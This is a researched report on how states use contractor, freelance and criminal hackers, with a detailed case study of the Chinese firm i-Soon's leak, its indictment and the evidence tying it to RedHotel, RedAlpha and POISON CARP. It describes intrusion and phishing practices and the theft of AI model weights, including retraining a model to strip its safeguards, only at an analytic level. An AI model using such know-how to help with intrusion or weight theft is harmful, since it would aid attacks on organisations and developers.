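# Contractor and Proxy Hackers in State Cyber Operations: Noise, Deniability and the Risk to AI Developers

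## Who hacks for a state, and how noise and deniability are judged

State-sponsored hacking is intrusion into computer networks on a government's behalf, usually to steal information and sometimes to disrupt or destroy. Some state-sponsored hackers are soldiers or intelligence officers. Others work for private companies, steal information independently and sell it, or are criminals who do occasional jobs for a security service. Outsiders like these have been involved since the field began. In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), a study of such hackers, Tim Maurer follows the historian Jason Healey in dating cyber conflict from 1986, when German hackers searched thousands of US computer files and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet security agency.

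*Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of Maurer's book, lists four reasons governments use private hackers. Private hackers often had the skills before the state did. Using them lets the state deny its involvement. It is also cheaper than open conflict and avoids the loss of soldiers' lives. Finally, hackers with ties to the government are less likely to attack it.

### From salaried officers to tolerated criminals

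The people who hack for states differ mainly in who pays them and how closely anyone supervises the work.

- State officers draw a government salary and take orders through a chain of command. Unit 61398 of the Chinese army is an example, as are the hacking units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.
- Staff of a front company are on the state's payroll too, behind a business name. Chosun Expo began as a joint e-commerce venture of the two Koreas, and North Korea kept it going after the South pulled out. According to Mannan, a manager oversaw the employees, a separate political attaché watched them, and the firm went on selling ordinary programming work to outside clients.
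- Contractors are private companies, or their staff, whom a state body pays for an intrusion, a tool or a batch of stolen data. The contract is the means of control, and it can be strict or slack. US Cyber Command requires its contractors' staff to be citizens with top secret clearance and forbids remote work. i-Soon, the Chinese company whose files leaked in 2024, sold to dozens of local police and intelligence bureaus.
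- Freelancers have no standing contract. They break in first and earn something only if a buyer turns up, a practice known as speculative hacking. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes one of them, Yin KeCheng, who hoped in 2013 that stolen US data would fetch enough for a car. The state's control amounts to the choice of whether to buy.
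- Criminal proxies live on ransom, fraud and theft, and the state often pays them in protection from arrest. Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026), in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, describe Russian ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money. The gangs leave Russian and allied targets alone, and intelligence officers sometimes influence what they do.

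Volunteers who attack for a cause differ somewhat from all of these. KillNet, a pro-Russian group, mostly floods websites with traffic until they stop working. Hakmeh and her co-authors judge that such groups largely direct themselves, while Russian state media publicize them.

People move between these types, and some belong to two at once. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that criminal organisations sometimes consist of moonlighting state hackers, who use their skills or access for private profit. In one well-documented case, members of the Chinese group APT41 spied for the state and also stole for themselves.

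### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

The type of hacker involved does not establish how close the state was to an operation. Maurer's book classifies cases by what the state does. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018) quotes the book's definition of a proxy as an intermediary who carries out or directly contributes to an offensive operation that a beneficiary knowingly enables, "actively or passively". The word "passively" broadens the definition considerably, to include a government that merely looks away.

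In delegation, the state hands over a task but keeps effective control of whoever performs it. Maurer compares this to a tight leash, and his model case is the United States, which uses written contracts and security clearances.

Under orchestration, a state gives money, intelligence or logistical help to people who already share its aims, but does not control them closely. From 2012, Iran coordinated students who had been hacking independently and paid them to act against the United States. Syria did something similar with the Syrian Electronic Army.

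Sanctioning here means permitting. The state knows what the hackers are doing and could stop them, but does not. Maurer finds this mostly in the former Soviet Union, where many skilled people lacked jobs, law enforcement was weak, and the authorities tolerated crime as long as the victims were abroad.

A country can move along this scale. In Maurer's account, China went from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao, and then to delegation under Xi Jinping from 2013.

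Maurer's categories are hard to separate in practice. In 2007 a pro-Russian youth movement knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites offline after Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue. Mannan reports that Maurer classes the attack as sanctioning, but Weber reports that Maurer also coined "Blitz Orchestration" for the quick mobilisation of patriotic hackers against Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine. Both labels can fit because outsiders seldom see what passed between the attackers and officials beforehand. Weber also doubts that delegation is as businesslike as Maurer describes. Requiring contractors to be citizens with clearances selects for loyalty as well as skill, and shared loyalty is supposed to be what distinguishes orchestration.

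### Why a state cannot simply order careful work

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises when the principal cannot watch the work and the agent has different goals.

Suppose an intelligence bureau pays a company to steal the email on a foreign ministry's server. The bureau gets the email but does not see whether the hackers rented new servers for the job or reused old ones, whether they cleaned up afterwards, or how many other networks they entered on the way. The bureau wants the theft to stay secret, but the company wants to make a profit, and careful work takes hours that the bureau cannot check.

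If an intrusion is exposed, the sponsoring state suffers most of the harm. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, lists reputational, legal and material damage to its foreign relations. A hacker who stays in their home country, out of reach of foreign police, may lose little beyond the freedom to travel.

A state can screen hackers before hiring them, monitor them during the work, and hire several so that they compete. Competition is probably the least effective of these remedies against carelessness, because a state that cannot see the quality of the work cannot reward it. With freelancers, the state has hardly any remedy, because it learns what they have to offer only after the intrusion is over.

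The more a state trains, equips and directs a hacker, the more capable the hacker becomes, but the more evidence links the two. Canfil therefore predicts that a state gains most from outsourcing when private hackers are both skilled and sympathetic, because it need only decline to prosecute them. When the target is well defended and the hackers would need a lot of help, the state may do better to use its own people. These predictions come from a formal model of benefits and drawbacks, not from a count of cases, so they still need to be tested.

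Salaried officers are also agents with careers and budgets of their own, and their superiors cannot watch everything they do, so they differ from contractors only in degree. Carelessness may also come from impunity. In a 2018 article for the political science site Good Authority, Maurer wrote that attackers "can afford to be sloppy" when they are beyond the reach of US agencies and have few consequences to fear. That applies to an officer in Moscow as much as to a contractor in Chengdu, so a contractor's carelessness alone is not evidence that outsourcing caused it.

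### Sloppy, loud and deniable

People who call an operation "noisy" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

An operation is sloppy when the hackers make avoidable errors, which investigators can count. Investigators look for tools and infrastructure (the servers and internet addresses the hackers work from) that turn up at one victim after another. They also look for traces such as an account in someone's real name or a forgotten web shell (a small program on a hacked server that lets an intruder return). But reuse is not always a mistake. Hakmeh and colleagues describe Russian state groups that deliberately route operations through criminals' servers to blur the trail. Two teams may also have bought the same tool from one supplier.

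An operation is loud when somebody is likely to notice it while it is under way. Noise can be measured by the number of victims, since each one is another chance of discovery, by visible damage, or, most directly, by the time between entry and detection. The security company CrowdStrike estimated that intruders had been inside the Democratic National Committee's servers for more than a year before anyone caught them in 2016. ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?* reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, was in the US electric grid undetected for nearly a year.

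Such figures depend on the defender as well as the attacker, because a victim who doesn't look for intrusions won't find them. They also omit undiscovered intrusions, which are presumably the quietest. Some operations are loud on purpose. Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, and its planners can hardly have expected it to go unnoticed.

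An operation is deniable when the sponsoring state can still dispute that it ordered the intrusion. Sukin and Hedgecock, in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, describe deniability as obscuring who did what in order to limit accountability. The natural measure is the time until someone publicly names a person, a company or an agency. Which of these is named also matters, because a government can call a hacker a criminal or a company a private business, but it is much harder for it to deny involvement once an accuser has tied the work to one of its own agencies.

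An operation that engineers can trace to a state can still be deniable in law, because technical and legal attribution have different standards. Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. The legal chapter of the Hakmeh study, which Chatham House (2026) also publishes separately, divides it into technical, political and legal kinds. Technical attribution rests on forensic analysis of malicious software, servers and working habits. Political attribution is a government's public accusation. Legal attribution requires that the act count as the state's own under international law. A state agency's conduct meets that requirement, and a contracted company's may, depending on contract terms that are hard to prove. According to Mannan, Maurer thinks the legal tests of direction and control are "so high that they are unlikely to be useful" in most situations that politicians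 face.

The date of a public accusation doesn't reliably show when the accuser knew who was responsible. Maurer wrote in Good Authority that, for the US government, attribution had become a question of how long it takes and whether officials are willing to disclose what they know. A three-year gap between an attack and an accusation may mean that the investigation took three years, or that it took six months and officials then held back for diplomatic reasons. There is a separate dispute over whether denial still protects a state that everyone suspects.

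The three properties do not always occur together. KillNet's attacks on Western government websites were extremely loud, yet Russia could disown them as the work of volunteers. The intruders at the Democratic National Committee were quiet for a year. CrowdStrike then linked them to two Russian groups, but Vladimir Putin still denied that the Russian state was responsible. Hackers can also be sloppy without being loud if they make their mistakes in a network that nobody is monitoring.

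### What a group name refers to

Investigators usually start by grouping similar traces from many victims rather than starting with a suspect. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, clusters activity by behaviour, associates the clusters with temporary groups and only then decides whether to name a group formally.

Each security firm has its own scheme for naming hacking groups. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", and Mandiant, a security firm now part of Google, assigned many of the APT numbers. Microsoft uses weather terms. "Typhoon" marks a group it attributes to China, with the word before it identifying the particular group, and "Storm" followed by four digits marks a cluster still under study. CrowdStrike uses animals, such as pandas for China and bears for Russia. In July 2026 Google began replacing its numbers with two-word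 names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renames APT41 as SPIRE CASTLE, in which "castle" stands for China. Most of the literature still uses the older names.

One set of hackers can therefore have many names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*, which introduced a joint glossary with CrowdStrike in 2025, gives the example of a group known as Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. The FBI lists eight names for i-Soon's activities. The names are not exact synonyms, because each firm sees only its own customers' networks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, warns that different organisations' groups may overlap only in part.

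A group name marks a cluster of behaviour. The people behind it may be one team, several companies, or part of a company that also does other work. In 2025 SentinelOne's *China's Covert Capabilities* traced more than ten patents for intrusive data-collection tools to firms that US indictments connect with the group Hafnium. Many of the capabilities had gone unreported. Dakota Cary, an adviser to the company's research arm, told The Hacker News (2025) that this exposed a deficiency in the usual practice of tying clusters of activity to a named actor. That deficiency can distort measures of noise, because a name that covers two firms combines their victims and makes the group look noisier than either firm was, while the victims of a firm with eight names may be split among eight groups.

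Linking a cluster to actual people is harder still. Sophos' *Counter Threat Unit researchers publish threat group definitions* says this takes much time and effort unless the hackers make gross security errors or a government publishes what it knows. The public evidence is therefore skewed toward contractors who slipped up, suffered a leak or were indicted, and they may be worse at hiding than contractors in general.

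### Model weights as a target

State hackers mostly steal information for someone to read, such as e-mails, personnel files and designs. The weights of an AI model, by contrast, are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Training a leading model takes a very large amount of computing power and specialist labour, but copying the finished weights only requires transferring large files.

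Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge or consent, and can retrain it to remove refusals and other safeguards. A state might want the weights to avoid the cost of a training run, to use a model that the developer keeps from the public, to adapt it for military or intelligence work, or to search it for weaknesses in systems that a rival relies on. The state would still need enough chips to run the model, and its engineers would not learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. For the developer, detecting the theft quickly matters more than identifying the culprit quickly, because the developer can still stop the theft during the transfer but cannot retrieve the file by having someone indicted later.

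## i-Soon: a low-paid hacking company selling to Chinese police and spies

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous account began uploading internal files from the Shanghai security company Anxun Information Technology, better known as i-Soon, to GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. GitHub soon removed the files, but analysts and journalists around the world already had copies. The leak contained 577 documents, according to Defense One's *China is turning to private firms for offensive cyber operations*.

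The documents include thousands of chat messages, a five-page table of contracts going back to 2016, price lists, product manuals and staff lists. According to Krebs on Security, a news site on computer crime, they contain no raw stolen data, but many record how far i-Soon got into a victim's network and what kinds of data it found there.

### Whether the files are genuine, and who leaked them

Agence France-Presse could not immediately verify the leaked files (Taipei Times, 2024), and SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* described their authenticity as undecided. Within days, two i-Soon employees confirmed the leak to the Associated Press. *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (Bajak and Kang, 2024) reports that the company and the Chinese police were both investigating how it happened.

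Technical evidence also suggests that the files are genuine. *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) compares them with intrusions already tracked by its publisher, Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on hackers. For example, the files list data taken from Nepal Telecom in May 2021, the same month Recorded Future saw what looked like data moving from Nepal Telecom to a server controlled by a Chinese hacking group. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forger could have copied it from Recorded Future's earlier publications. But a forger would also have had to invent years of office talk about pay, sales and gambling, and find two employees to vouch for it.

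Genuine files can still contain false claims. Bernsen (2024), who analysed the chats for the security firm Margin Research in *Same Same, but Different*, warns that they record one company's sales pitches and views of its industry. The security company HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon's tools for influencing social media looked overhyped and probably could not have affected public debate.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Mei Danowski, a former intelligence analyst who had written about i-Soon before the leak, told Krebs on Security that a disgruntled employee was probably responsible, because the files appeared on the first working day after the Chinese New Year and must have taken planning to collect. Dakota Cary of SentinelOne also suspected an insider. The email address behind the GitHub account dated from 15 January, a month before the upload. John Hultquist of Mandiant told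 Bajak and Kang that the leaker could also have been a rival intelligence service or a rival contractor, and the French researcher Baptiste Robert included US cyber operators and their allies among the suspects.

SentinelOne thinks whoever chose the leaked files wanted to embarrass i-Soon. If so, the files probably contain more complaints and blunders than a random sample of the company's documents would.

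### A police supplier with a public client list

Wu Haibo, a former member of the 1990s hacker group Green Army, founded i-Soon in 2010. He was one of the "red hackers" who offered their skills to the Communist Party. OSSIR's *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak* (2024), a set of slides from a French security association, traces the firm's growth. i-Soon set up a penetration research department in 2013 and a Chengdu subsidiary for research and hacking in 2015, then opened branches in Yunnan and Jiangsu to find regional customers. The antivirus company Qihoo 360 was among its investors.

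i-Soon did not hide its connection with the police. It was a certified supplier to the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) and held a state secrecy licence. Until the leak, according to Bajak and Kang, its website had a page of clients with the MPS at the top, followed by 11 provincial-level security bureaus and some 40 municipal police departments. It was therefore quite unlike a front company. The hacking itself had a cover name. Internally, i-Soon called it "penetration testing", which normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to see whether it is secure.

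That detail comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which a New York grand jury returned in 2024 and prosecutors made public on 5 March 2025. It charges eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers with conspiring to break into computers and commit wire fraud between about 2016 and 2023. The indictment is more specific than the leak about individual victims, but everything in it is an allegation that no court has tested.

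Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MPS and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. These bureaus sometimes operated independently, and i-Soon courted many of them separately. Recorded Future found military customers in the files as well. It also found that police bureaus were buying data stolen from foreign governments and telephone companies, a kind of spying that outsiders had tended to attribute to the MSS. Cary argues that much of this foreign hacking served domestic policing. A police force that wants to follow Uyghurs or Tibetans abroad can use airline records and telephone data from the countries they pass through.

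i-Soon's next target is hard to predict because its customers are so varied. SentinelOne concludes that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones, since a different bureau may place the next order.

i-Soon was small for its industry. Staff counts range from 72 in its registration documents to 159 in a leaked company list, with 122 of the 159 in Chengdu. Prosecutors put the number at over 100 "at certain times". Accounts of its revenue differ more. Bernsen found that Wu claimed 70 million yuan, or about $9.7 million, for 2021 in the chats. According to the indictment, the company took in tens of millions of dollars in or around that year and expected about $75 million by 2025. Prosecutors may have had better records, or one of the figures may include money that the other omits. The executives' forecasts deserve little weight, because they were looking for investors and,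 according to Krebs on Security, spent much of their time discussing flagging sales.

### How i-Soon won work and filled orders

Chinese agencies formally put work out to tender, but personal ties mattered a great deal in practice. *Inside Chinese hacking company's culture of influence, alcohol and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024) describes executives entertaining officials at banquets and late-night drinking sessions, agreeing with competitors to rig bids, and paying "introduction fees" of thousands of dollars to people who brought in projects. Choosing suppliers this way does not favor companies that hack carefully and cover their tracks.

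i-Soon also worked through other companies. Bernsen describes Qi Anxin, a large listed security company, as its prime contractor (the firm that wins a government contract and passes parts of it on), its competitor and a potential investor, all at once. Chengdu 404, the company behind much of APT41's work, was another competitor and business partner. Further down the chain, a startup called NoSugarTech rented i-Soon a flaw in the messaging service QQ, for a fee each time i-Soon used it. With every extra link, the official who wanted the information knows less about who is breaking in and how.

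i-Soon's clients periodically sent it lists of targets, and their orders could be quite exact. In contract requirements, a branch of the People's Liberation Army in Hubei and the police in the city of Haikou called for the contents of victims' mailboxes at regular intervals. According to Defense One's article, i-Soon also had a contract with police in Bayingol, in Xinjiang, that covered the email of Uyghur emigrants and their families, along with airline and telephone databases abroad. Bajak and Kang describe a draft contract for Xinjiang police with similar contents, but could not tell whether anyone had signed it.

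The indictment describes the closest supervision. Prosecutors allege that in December 2016 Wang Liyu, an MPS officer in Chengdu, told i-Soon to attack the website of a New York newspaper that opposes the Chinese Communist Party, and i-Soon temporarily knocked it offline by flooding it with traffic. The following May, Wang gave the company the username and password of the site's administrator account. In September a second officer, Sheng Jing of Shenzhen, had i-Soon work out which internet addresses inside China had visited the site, so that the police could look for dissidents, and i-Soon sold the MPS the resulting spreadsheet. This fits what Maurer calls delegation, under close supervision, because the officers supplied a password and asked for a particular list rather than just placing an order.

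Some customers did the hacking themselves with i-Soon's products. The company sold a platform for sending deceptive emails, another for cracking passwords, and tools for getting into Outlook, Gmail and Twitter accounts. It also trained police officers to hack without its help. According to the indictment, the MPS used i-Soon's Gmail tool in 2018 to access the account of an employee at a second New York newspaper. An investigator who traced that intrusion to i-Soon's software could still have misidentified who carried it out.

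Almost none of the contracts in the leaked table are marked as classified, according to Defense One's article. The article suggests that one practical reason to hire such firms is that they can quickly take on staff for unclassified work, without waiting for the security clearances that the government requires of its own employees. Skipping clearances also means that a bureau knows less about its hackers.

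### Breaking in first and finding a buyer afterwards

Prosecutors allege that part of i-Soon's business was speculative hacking. In those cases a contractor with dozens of standing customers behaved like a freelancer.

The New York State Assembly was one such target. According to the indictment, i-Soon employees tried to get into several of its email accounts in July 2022, succeeded with at least one, and copied the contents. They then tried to sell the emails to several MSS branch offices. They tried to attract interest with a message that members of a religious organisation banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative. The indictment does not mention a sale.

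Intrusions that i-Soon carried out on speculation could also lead to government direction. Prosecutors allege that the company broke into the mail server of a large American religious organisation and gained access to the email addresses of about 200 employees and executives. When members of the conspiracy offered this access to the two ministries, at least one agency, which had not ordered the intrusion, responded with further interest and direction.

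Hackers can lose stolen access before they sell it. The indictment alleges that in late 2022 Chen Cheng, i-Soon's co-founder and chief operating officer, was trying to sell access to several mailboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry to the MSS. An associate had opened the mailboxes and given Chen samples, but never got back in. The indictment describes Chen as a former employee by then, so people who left i-Soon could evidently stay in the same trade. Such a seller has good reason to keep a large stock of victims, since some will cut off access and others will interest no buyer.

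i-Soon resold other people's thefts as well. Prosecutors say that Zhou Shuai, a data broker, used the company to sell data that the freelancer Yin Kecheng had stolen. The Justice Department's account of this wider market, as reported in The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*, is that hackers "cast a wide net" and searched the catch for anything saleable. This created more victims and left more systems open to other intruders. Hackers sold some of what the Chinese government did not want to third parties.

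When a contractor hacks speculatively, a state bureau can truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but it has no chance to weigh the diplomatic risk beforehand. Selling the stolen data also means more people learn of the intrusion. To find a buyer for the Assembly's emails, i-Soon had to describe them to several offices, most of which presumably had no use for them.

### What payment per mailbox rewards

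According to the indictment, i-Soon charged the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each mailbox it successfully hacked, and more if the customer wanted the contents analysed. A leaked price list also includes continuous monitoring of an email address, at $125,000 for one year or $300,000 for three. Data from a whole institution could sell for less than the top price for one mailbox. i-Soon received about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and less for data from other ministries.

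The following example shows the incentive that per-mailbox pricing creates. The price is within the alleged range, but all the other figures are invented.

Suppose a hacked mailbox sells for $30,000, and i-Soon has $50,000 to spend on hacking some. It can work quickly, using old servers and preparing little, or carefully, using new servers, approaching each target slowly and cleaning up afterwards.

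| | Quick work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $500 | $2,500 |
| Attempts for $50,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 10% |
| Mailboxes sold | 5 | 2 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance that one attempt leads investigators to the company | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of at least one such exposure | 63% | 4% |

The last row assumes that the attempts are independent. The chance that none of 100 quick attempts exposes the company is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 63%.

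Quick work earns the company $90,000 more than careful work but raises the chance of exposure by about 59 percentage points. Careful work is therefore the better choice only if an exposure would cost the company more than about $150,000 ($90,000 divided by 0.59). It may well cost less than that for a firm whose staff live in China and whose main customers are Chinese police. The government would lose more from an exposure than the company would, but the price of a mailbox does not include that loss.

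The result depends on how much care improves the odds of success. If careful attempts succeeded one time in four, the two methods would earn the same. Against a target where quick attempts never work, only careful work earns anything. So payment per result encourages carelessness mainly against weakly defended victims. It also gives a company little reason to attack strongly defended ones unless a customer offers much more.

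In practice, i-Soon cared about detection. Its rules for spear phishing (tailored messages that trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file) began "No batch sending, no batch sending, no batch sending", and told employees to chat with a target before sending any link. If the target notices the trick, the company has no mailbox to sell. Under contracts for regular deliveries, the hackers have to stay unnoticed for as long as the customer is paying. Neither arrangement rewards care about traces that investigators may piece together years later. Given these incentives, i-Soon should have tried to be quiet while it worked and cared much less about being sloppy, which fits what analysts later found on its servers.

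### Few capable intruders and many borrowed tools

In March 2022 an i-Soon employee wrote that only four or five people in their department could break into a network. Bernsen concludes that the company could not have competed on its own in the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest where leading hackers demonstrate new flaws in widely used software.

The chats show a discontented workplace. Employees complained about long hours and low pay, and some hoped to move to Qi Anxin. Staff told their bosses how much they had just lost gambling on their phones at work. In one conversation, an employee reported breaking into a university they thought was on the latest target list, then learned that it wasn't. The supervisor dismissed the mistake as an accident. The break-in gave another victim a chance to notice the hackers, without serving any customer.

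i-Soon's low-paid staff had capable tools. Recorded Future concluded from leaked manuals that i-Soon very likely used and sold ShadowPad and Winnti, two families of malicious software that Chinese state groups had shared privately for years. The company probably also developed one of the methods used to hide ShadowPad from security software. Bajak and Kang report that analysts saw nothing especially new or powerful in the leak. But ShadowPad already worked well enough that more than thirteen Chinese groups used it.

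i-Soon also advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", meaning a stock of software flaws for which the makers had no fix. Much of what it had seems to have come from others. Besides renting from NoSugarTech, it could benefit from a system of distribution that its founders discussed in the chats. By their account, the MPS obtained the trial code that contestants had submitted to the Tianfu Cup and passed it to the police in Jiangsu province, who gave it to the city of Wuxi. Police there and elsewhere could hand such "semi-finished" flaws to companies to complete. Wu compared the process to a group writing assignment.

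This means the skill of a contractor's own staff is an unreliable guide to what it can do. Four or five competent intruders are a much more serious threat if a police bureau gives them a working zero-day. It is unclear how often this happened at i-Soon. The attacks in the indictment rely mostly on phishing. The indictment also mentions a flaw in the website of the first New York newspaper, but does not describe it as a zero-day.

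Despite poor morale, i-Soon hacked many organizations. Recorded Future counted victims in at least 22 countries, most often governments, telephone companies and universities. It also connects i-Soon with RedHotel, which it regarded as one of the most active Chinese state-sponsored groups.

### The servers that tied i-Soon to three hacking groups

Before the leak, analysts treated RedHotel, RedAlpha and POISON CARP as separate groups because they worked in very different ways. RedHotel broke into networks, RedAlpha stole passwords on a large scale through fake login pages, and POISON CARP targeted Tibetans' mobile phones. Recorded Future now thinks all three were probably teams within i-Soon. It says the leak and "lax operational security" revealed the connection.

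Shared tools would not have been enough, since ShadowPad and Winnti belonged to many groups. The evidence consists mainly of servers and names.

- POISON CARP. In January 2023 an i-Soon employee sent a colleague the address and login of a demonstration server. The same internet address had hosted a web domain that Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, had published in 2019 in its report on attacks against Tibetans. In 2018 and 2019 a domain containing i-Soon's own name had also shared servers with POISON CARP's domains. Its registration was in the name of Zheng Huadong, which is the name of a senior i-Soon executive.
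- RedAlpha. In 2018 the domain with i-Soon's name shared a server with two others that led to a large set of RedAlpha's fake login pages. Someone had registered several of RedAlpha's domains through a personal messaging account belonging to a "Liang Guodong". That account also appeared on Liang's blog, and an early version of i-Soon's website linked to the blog.
- RedHotel. Domains that Liang's email address had registered shared a server with a domain whose other branches RedHotel used. Several of the victims in the leaked files also matched RedHotel's known victims, sometimes to the month.

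Recorded Future describes several of these servers as dedicated, which makes it less likely that the domains shared them by coincidence than if each server had thousands of unrelated customers. The personal names also make coincidence less likely. In the indictment, prosecutors also allege that Wu Haibo's name was on the registrations of domains that i-Soon used for hacking between 2013 and 2019, and that an email address associated with Liang, one of the ten people charged, appeared on a phishing site's registration.

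i-Soon could have avoided these errors, such as registering a phishing site through an account that also appeared on a personal blog, but it got away with them for years. Most of the server overlaps date from 2017 to 2019. Recorded Future wrote publicly about the Liang persona in 2022, and the accounting firm PwC presented some of the connections at a conference in 2023. The errors gave analysts evidence linking the three groups, but it became clear that they all belonged to one company only when someone, apparently an insider, published i-Soon's files.

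There is much less evidence on loudness, because the files and the indictment usually do not show when a victim first noticed an intrusion. Some operations were inherently loud, such as the flood of traffic that took the newspaper's website offline. Others seem to have gone on for some time. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon had access to a US state university's systems from at least February to April 2020, and that it broke into the religious organisation's mail server before 2022 and again in 2022 and 2023.

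The leak changed habits only slightly at first. An employee told Bajak and Kang that staff had heard at a meeting that the leak would not affect business much and that they should carry on as normal. Recorded Future saw RedAlpha register a new phishing domain on 27 February 2024, eleven days after the upload began. In early March, a domain analysts had already linked to RedHotel began using a new server, which then communicated with another known server.

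### Attempts and successes against Western targets

Soon after the leak, the Associated Press reported that an initial review of the files found no indication of a successful hack of any NATO country. Other early analyses disagreed. SentinelOne listed NATO itself among the apparent victims, and Krebs on Security described intrusions into British government systems. Recorded Future said only that i-Soon might have targeted the United States, Britain and NATO, but it did find a clear case in Türkiye, a NATO member. The files list the country's national science and technology research council as compromised in 2020, and Recorded Future's own data showed the council's mail server communicating regularly with a server that RedHotel controlled.

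A year later, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, listed the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Commerce among the "victims of i-Soon's hacking". According to the indictment, however, both hacking attempts failed.

| US target | Date | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party | 2016–2017 | Website offline for a time; emails of the chief editor and a vice president stolen |
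| Defense Intelligence Agency | October 2017 | Phishing emails to more than 100 accounts; failed |
| Second New York newspaper | 2018 | One employee's email account opened |
| Department of Commerce and its International Trade Administration | May 2018 | Phishing emails to about 63 accounts; failed |
| Texas human rights organisation | 2018–2020 | Police requests and one attempt on the website; no success alleged |
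| News service with US government funding, and an affiliate | 2019 and 2022 | Emails stolen both times |
| State research university | February–April 2020 | About 21 user accounts reached; data stolen |
| Religious organisation | Before 2022, and 2022–2023 | Mail server compromised; about 200 addresses reached |
| New York State Assembly | July 2022 | At least one mailbox copied |

In this list, i-Soon succeeded against newspapers, a university, a church body and a state legislature, but failed against federal agencies. Prosecutors say the attempt on the Commerce Department failed partly because the International Trade Administration required a second proof of identity besides a password. That attempt is also only loosely linked to i-Soon, because Liang Guodong, who allegedly sent the emails, had left the company by then.

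Nine targets are too few to establish a rule, and the list leaves out any intrusion that investigators missed or chose not to mention. But the two failures resemble the quick work in the worked example, with a fake login page and emails to dozens or hundreds of accounts. Sending that many emails also appears to conflict with the rule against batch sending, although the indictment does not date the rules, and i-Soon may have adopted them after campaigns like these. The company did better against national governments outside the United States. Prosecutors allege that it or its associates got into mailboxes at the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. Some of these mailboxes contained correspondence with American officials, so a contractor could read part of the State Department's diplomacy without breaking into its systems.

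European governments have made broader claims with less detail. The UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025) accuses i-Soon of targeting more than 80 government and private computer systems around the world. The formal reasons for the British sanctions, reproduced by the sanctions database Firmas.lv, refer to "actual or attempted" access without separating the two. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) goes further, alleging that i-Soon targeted critical infrastructure and state functions in member states and "accessed and sold classified information". It does not identify the information, its owner or the buyer. If the information belonged to a member state, this would be the most serious success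 any government has publicly attributed to i-Soon, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

### Charges, sanctions and China's response

All ten defendants were at large when the charges became public in March 2025. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about them, and the Justice Department seized the main web domain that i-Soon used for advertising. The maximum sentences are five years for the computer conspiracy and twenty for the wire fraud conspiracy. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon's employees knew their work could lead to US charges and sanctions. Bernsen found chats about the earlier case against Chengdu 404 in which i-Soon's founders implied that they were drinking companions of several of the accused. A Chengdu 404 researcher later applied for a job at i-Soon.

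An i-Soon representative told Bajak and Kang in February 2024 that an official statement would follow, but the company had still not commented on the documents when Kang and Soo's article appeared in March. A year later, calls to the phone numbers in its Chinese company registration went unanswered, according to Fortune (2025).

Britain imposed sanctions on i-Soon on 9 December 2025. The EU followed on 16 March 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersecurity* (2026), and listed Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng personally. The EU listing still describes i-Soon as a company that offers hacking for hire, with Wu as chief executive and Chen as chief operating officer. This seems inconsistent with the indictment, which describes Chen as a former employee in 2022. The listing also does not establish how much work the company still gets. None of the ten appears to have been arrested by late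 2026.

Chinese officials have rejected each accusation. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, called the American charges a "smear", Newser's *US Charges 12 Chinese Nationals in Global Cybercrime* (2025) reports. Beijing called the British sanctions "political manipulation", according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025). In March 2026 it condemned the European measures as "unlawful" and urged Brussels to "rectify its erroneous practices", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China calls latest EU cyber sanctions ‘unlawful’* (2026).

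## APT41 and Chengdu 404: state espionage and private crime by the same people

APT41 is a Chinese hacking group that has spied on telephone companies, drug makers and Hong Kong activists. It has also stolen video-game currency, demanded ransoms and mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. US prosecutors connect much of this to Chengdu 404, a private security company that competed with i-Soon and also did business with it. When i-Soon hacked on speculation, it still needed an official to buy the results, whereas Chengdu 404's hackers allegedly had ways to make money without a government customer.

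### How analysts connected the spying with the theft

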